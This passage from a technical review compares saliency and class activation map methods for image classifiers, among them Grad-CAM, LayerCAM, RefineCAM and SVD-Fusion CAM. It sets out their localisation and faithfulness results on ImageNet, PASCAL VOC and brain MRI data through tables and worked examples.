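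The removal scores may still make the new map look better than it is. Shu trained the backward steps to reproduce the photograph, so the map probably contains many of the photograph's edges, which may improve its deletion score, as with guided backpropagation. The comparison includes neither an edge detector, which would have been a useful control, nor another per-pixel method. The class activation methods may also have performed worse than they can, since Grad-CAM's highest point was on the pet in only 38% of photographs, which is low for animals that usually fill much of the frame.

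### Which comparisons hold across metrics

The most consistent result is that Grad-CAM at the last layer of a convolutional network does better than integrated gradients at the input. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests with black fill on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, using three collections of photographs. Grad-CAM scored between 14.6 and 15.0 and integrated gradients between 18.2 and 18.6, where lower is better. Score-CAM was close to Grad-CAM. Black fill should, if anything, help integrated gradients, which usually compares each pixel with black. The trends stayed the same with blurring, noise and other fills.

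Grad-CAM also led on ROAR, on the faithfulness estimate for ResNet-50, on the restoration curves in the XRAI study and in most localisation tests on convolutional networks. These tests all have flaws, but not all the same ones. Deletion can favour scattered maps and ROAR favours smooth ones, yet Grad-CAM led on both. In these settings, a Grad-CAM map is therefore the better guide to the general area that matters. Its advantage comes as much from the layer where it is usually applied and the smoothness of its maps as from its formula, since integrated gradients matched it on mosaics when researchers computed them at the final layer or blurred their maps.

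The lead doesn't extend reliably to transformers. In the August 2026 benchmark, integrated gradients had a better faithfulness estimate than Grad-CAM on five of the seven transformer networks. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.016 to 0.013 on ViT-B/16. The two exceptions were the EfficientViT networks, where Grad-CAM located objects worst.

It also does not extend to per-pixel methods as a group. LRP did well on both deletion and localisation in the certified tests, and Shu's fine-grained map beat all three class activation methods on deletion, insertion and the pointing game. Elisha and colleagues got their best deletion scores, 11.2 to 11.7, from a method some of them had developed, which integrates gradients over the input and several layers.

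## Methods that add pixel detail to class activation maps

Per-pixel maps are detailed but often scattered, while class activation maps locate the right area on a grid too coarse to show its shape. XRAI and SWAG combine the two approaches by taking borders from segments of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, RefineCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM get the extra detail from the network instead, either by tracing gradients back to the pixels or by using earlier layers with finer grids. It is still unclear how much of the detail these four methods add reflects the classifier's evidence.

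### Why early layers make weaker maps

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the four stages of ResNet-50 end in grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. Each cell in the first grid covers 4 by 4 pixels. But early filters have small receptive fields and respond mostly to simple features such as edges, which may appear in both a bird and the fence behind it.

In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) computed Grad-CAM maps at the end of each of VGG-16's five stages, used an algorithm to choose the thresholds, and compared the highlighted regions with object masks from PASCAL VOC. The average IoU was 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14 at the first four stages and 0.25 at the last.

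Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *Relevance-CAM* (2021) that Grad-CAM also gives early feature maps poor weights, because gradients become noisier as they pass back through more layers. Their method, Relevance-CAM, still uses one weight per feature map but computes it with layer-wise relevance propagation. They compared the maps with bounding boxes on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

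| IoU with boxes | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Stage 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Stage 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Stage 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With better weights, the map from the finest grid overlaps the boxes almost as well as the map from the coarsest, so early layers contain more information about the object's location than Grad-CAM can extract.

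In a second test, Lee and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring half of each photograph and measured the average drop in class probability. For Relevance-CAM, the drop was 22% with maps from the last stage and 39% with maps from the second stage. The early maps therefore preserved less of what the classifier needed, although they overlapped the boxes about as well. Finer maps may also cut the photograph into more ragged pieces, which could account for some of the difference.

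### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM gets its detail from guided backpropagation. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel:

Guided Grad-CAM_i = Grad-CAM_i × guided backpropagation_i

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM selects the area of the cat, and guided backpropagation fills in its stripes, ears and eyes.

*Grad-CAM* reports a test of whether people can tell which class such a map explains. The researchers showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing exactly two kinds of labelled object, with each map explaining one of the two. The workers named the right object 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so multiplying by the Grad-CAM map added class information that the sharp edges of guided backpropagation lacked.

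The edges that Guided Grad-CAM adds to Grad-CAM maps barely improved their match with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM. Occlusion maps are too smooth to test fine detail, so this comparison can't show whether Guided Grad-CAM highlights the right edges.

There is good reason to doubt that the edges in a Guided Grad-CAM map are the ones the classifier used. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph whatever the class, as Nie and colleagues proved for random networks. Grad-CAM varies too slowly across the image to separate adjacent edges, so a cat's stripe and the cushion seam beside it might both have a Grad-CAM value of 0.8. If guided backpropagation gives both edges 0.5, multiplying the two maps gives each a score of 0.4, even if the seam doesn't affect the classifier's output.

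The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors", because their maps kept clear edges when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. That description is slightly too strong for Guided Grad-CAM, since the workers could often tell the class from its maps. Guided Grad-CAM also did much better than Grad-CAM in CLEVR-XAI, but this is weaker evidence in its favour because almost any strong edge in those plain scenes belongs to an object.

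### LayerCAM

LayerCAM, also written Layer-CAM, makes early layers usable by giving each cell its own weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it for tasks that need pixel-accurate locations, such as learning to segment images from whole-image labels. The formula is

LayerCAM(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(∂F/∂A_k(i,j)) × A_k(i,j))

LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in setting negative slopes to zero. Suppose a cell has the values 2 and 3 in two feature maps, with slopes of 2 and −4. HiResCAM gives the cell 2 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −8, which counts against the class. LayerCAM changes the −4 to zero and gives the cell 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4.

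LayerCAM adds detail by combining maps from several layers. Dong and colleagues tested this on the PASCAL VOC masks by summing the maps from all five stages of VGG-16.

| Average IoU | Last stage only | All five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LayerCAM | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Adding early layers helped LayerCAM but harmed Grad-CAM. One remedy besides separate weights for each cell is to filter the gradients. When Dong and colleagues removed negative gradients before Grad-CAM's averaging step, the result for all five stages rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Also removing the weakest fifth of the positive gradients raised it to 0.28. On photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, this filtered version of Grad-CAM reached 0.35, compared with 0.29 for LayerCAM.

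Removing the negative slopes makes LayerCAM less specific to the class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classification layer of a network that recognises brain tumours. The maps from before and after had a rank correlation of 0.92 for LayerCAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. They computed both methods at the last convolutional layer, so the difference probably comes from how each method treats negative slopes. With random weights, about half the slopes are still positive, and adding up only the positive terms highlights cells with strong activations whatever the class. Guided backpropagation reproduces the photograph for a similar reason.

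LayerCAM did well on the disconnected photographs of Rao and colleagues because its score is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Elsewhere in the image, it may mostly highlight where the network's features are active. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues warn more generally that high resolution can amplify noise when a map is only weakly tied to the class.

### RefineCAM

Domeniconi and colleagues published RefineCAM in May 2026, together with their ARCC score. It starts with the map from an early layer l and multiplies it by the maps from all the deeper layers in a chosen list:

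RefineCAM_l(i) = Π M_l′(i), for all layers l′ ≥ l

Here M_l′ is the map from layer l′, enlarged to the size of the image. The method rescales the product to run from 0 to 1. A pixel keeps a high score only if it scores high in every layer's map. The maps can come from any class activation method.

The table shows the effect for two layers with invented values. The last column gives the average of the two maps for comparison.

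| Part of the photograph | Early map | Deep map | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's head | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bird's tail | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The early map highlights the fence by mistake, and the product almost removes it. But the deep map is zero at the tail, so the product is zero there too, whatever the early map shows. The average restores part of the tail but leaves the fence even brighter. If the classifier did use the fence, the product would be hiding real evidence.

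Domeniconi and colleagues applied RefineCAM to five methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average ARCC of the map from the shallowest stage before and after refinement. A higher ARCC is better. ShapleyCAM derives its weights from game theory, using first and second derivatives. DeepLIFT is a per-pixel method, so RefineCAM doesn't apply to it.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
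|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

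Refinement raised the scores of the first four methods on all three convolutional networks, sometimes only slightly. But on VGG11, DeepLIFT scored 0.54, higher than every refined map. Refinement lowered Guided Grad-CAM's scores on all four networks. Its maps are already sparse, so multiplying several of them may leave very little.

On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, refinement lowered the score of every method except Score-CAM, the only one of the five that doesn't use gradients. This suggests that gradients gave poor weights in at least one layer of this network, which would be enough to spoil the product of the layers' maps.

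Some of the improvement comes from contrast rather than from a better choice of pixels. If each of four layers gives one pixel 0.9 and another 0.7, the products are 0.66 and 0.24, so the second pixel falls from 78% of the first to 37%. ARCC gives higher scores to such concentrated maps. A second experiment by Domeniconi and colleagues separates the two effects by replacing the product with the geometric mean, which ranks the pixels in the same order because it is a root of the product. The ranking component of ARCC should be the same for both, but on 100 photographs the product scored 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.70 with LayerCAM, and 0.70 and 0.64 with Score-CAM.

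The main comparison also lacks an important control, which is an unrefined map from the last layer, where people normally use class activation methods. Its unrefined maps come from the shallowest stage, where these methods are weakest. The results therefore show that deep layers can clean up an early map, but not that the refined map is more faithful than an ordinary Grad-CAM++ map.

### SVD-Fusion CAM

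SVD-Fusion CAM, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues introduced in November 2026, keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix G, whose rows are cells and whose columns are feature maps, into a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a pattern over the cells, each v sets how much each feature map takes part in it, and σ is its strength. Keeping the first k patterns gives an approximation Ĝ, which supplies the weights:

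map(p) = ReLU(Σ_j Ĝ(p,j) × A_j(p)), for each cell p

When all patterns are included, this method is the same as HiResCAM. Suppose two feature maps each have two cells, and every activation is 1. The gradients are 4 and 0 in the first cell, and 0 and 1 in the second. HiResCAM gives the cells scores of 4 and 1, while Grad-CAM averages each map's gradients across the cells and gives both cells 2.5. The strongest pattern contains only the 4, so keeping only that pattern (k = 1) gives scores of 4 and 0.

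The second cell affects the class score, so the map in this example is more compact but less complete. The same happens on real images, where the strongest pattern in the last layer accounts for only 30% to 35% of the sum of squared gradients, and the first five together account for 63% to 69%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore attribute the better localisation to concentration rather than noise removal.

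The "fusion" in the name is a weighted average of maps from two layers with different grid sizes. For brain scans, the method weights an 8 by 8 grid and a 30 by 30 grid equally. For PASCAL VOC, it gives two thirds of the weight to a 7 by 7 grid and one third to a 28 by 28 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose these settings using separate images.

The method was tested on 859 MRI slices with tumour masks and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs with bounding boxes, using two versions of EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Lift is the mass fraction divided by the target's share of the image, so an evenly spread map has a lift of 1. The table gives the median lift, the pointing game score as a percentage, and the average IoU at a threshold of half the map's maximum.

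| Method | MRI, lift | MRI, pointing | MRI, IoU | VOC, lift | VOC, pointing | VOC, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 94.7 | 0.26 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer | 2.19 | 25.8 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 91.2 | 0.29 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 91.4 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7 | 0.15 | 1.37 | 84.8 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9 | 0.12 | 1.53 | 89.0 | 0.38 |

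The two-layer version improved on HiResCAM by 14% in lift and 18 percentage points in the pointing game on the MRI slices, and by 5% and 3 points on VOC. Nearly all of the improvement in the pointing game came from the second layer. Adding a layer didn't bring the same benefit when each feature map had a single weight. A control method of that kind fell from 20.5% to 18.7% on the MRI slices, and extra layers similarly harmed Grad-CAM in tests by Dong and colleagues.

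Even the best method's median map had only 4.8% of its score inside the tumour, compared with 4.0% for HiResCAM.

Deletion and insertion tests on 180 images from each collection showed no clear gain in faithfulness over HiResCAM. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion.

| Method | MRI, deletion | MRI, insertion | VOC, deletion | VOC, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
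| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |

The small lead over HiResCAM in MRI insertion was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two methods did not differ significantly on VOC insertion. On MRI deletion, the two-layer version did worse than Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that deletion guided by a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the scan less than one large hole does. But removing scattered pixels from photographs often lowers the class score quickly, so this explanation needs to be tested separately. The finer layer may also have moved the highlight closer to the tumour but away from the pixels the classifier relied on most.

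### Does the four-cell rule hold?

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose supplementing the last layer with a finer one when the target covers fewer than about four of the last layer's cells.

Consistent with the rule, adding the second layer helped small objects more than large ones. It raised the pointing-game score by 21.4 percentage points on VOC objects that cover less than 5% of the photograph, and by 1.0 point on those that cover more than 35%. Pituitary tumours cover an average of only 0.9 cells of the 8 by 8 grid. The last-layer map pointed to the tumour in 7.3% of slices, and the two-layer map did so in 27.7%.

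The threshold has weaker support. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the two versions on sets of progressively smaller VOC objects. Over all objects, the second layer slightly lowered the average mass fraction and IoU. This effect reversed, with both measures improving, as the average object size fell from 9.3% to 6.7% of the image, or from 4.5 to 3.3 cells.

That range includes the predicted four cells, but the prediction was about the map's highest point. In the pointing game, which tests that point, the second layer helped at every size. The MRI results don't show the effect changing sign at four cells either. Over all the tumours, which average 2.1 cells, the second layer slightly lowered the average mass fraction. The rule is a reasonable guide to when a finer layer is worth trying, but four cells is not a sharp limit.

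Tumour type matters as well as size. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other kinds of brain tumour, cover 2.5 and 3.0 cells on average, yet the two-layer map pointed to the glioma in 24% of slices and to the meningioma in 75%. Meningiomas have sharp margins, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. If the classifier uses the swelling, a faithful map should extend outside the tumour mask, even on a finer grid.

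### Better location is not a better border

The VOC results don't measure how closely a map follows an object's outline, because the reference is a box. A perfect outline of a round object has an IoU of 0.79 with its box, while a highlight that also fills the background in the box's corners has an IoU of 1. The boxes cover 44% of the photograph on average, which favours broad highlights and helps explain why SVD-Fusion CAM has a lower IoU than Grad-CAM on VOC.

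For objects that cover less than 10% of the photograph, the two-layer version had the highest IoU at the usual threshold, 0.33, with HiResCAM close behind. At a threshold of 0.7, LayerCAM led 0.33 to 0.21.

The MRI masks are a better reference, and the highlights match the tumour's outline poorly on them. A highlight that contained the whole tumour but was more than six times as large would get an IoU of 0.15. SVD-Fusion CAM and LayerCAM did not differ significantly in IoU, although their pointing-game scores were far apart.

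The finer grid could place a border more accurately because its cells are about 8 pixels wide instead of 30. But half of each MRI map still comes from the coarse grid, and none of these studies computed a boundary score. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already multiplied shallow and deep feature maps and reported sharper boundaries. Its main results, however, are for boxes drawn around the output of an additional segmentation model.
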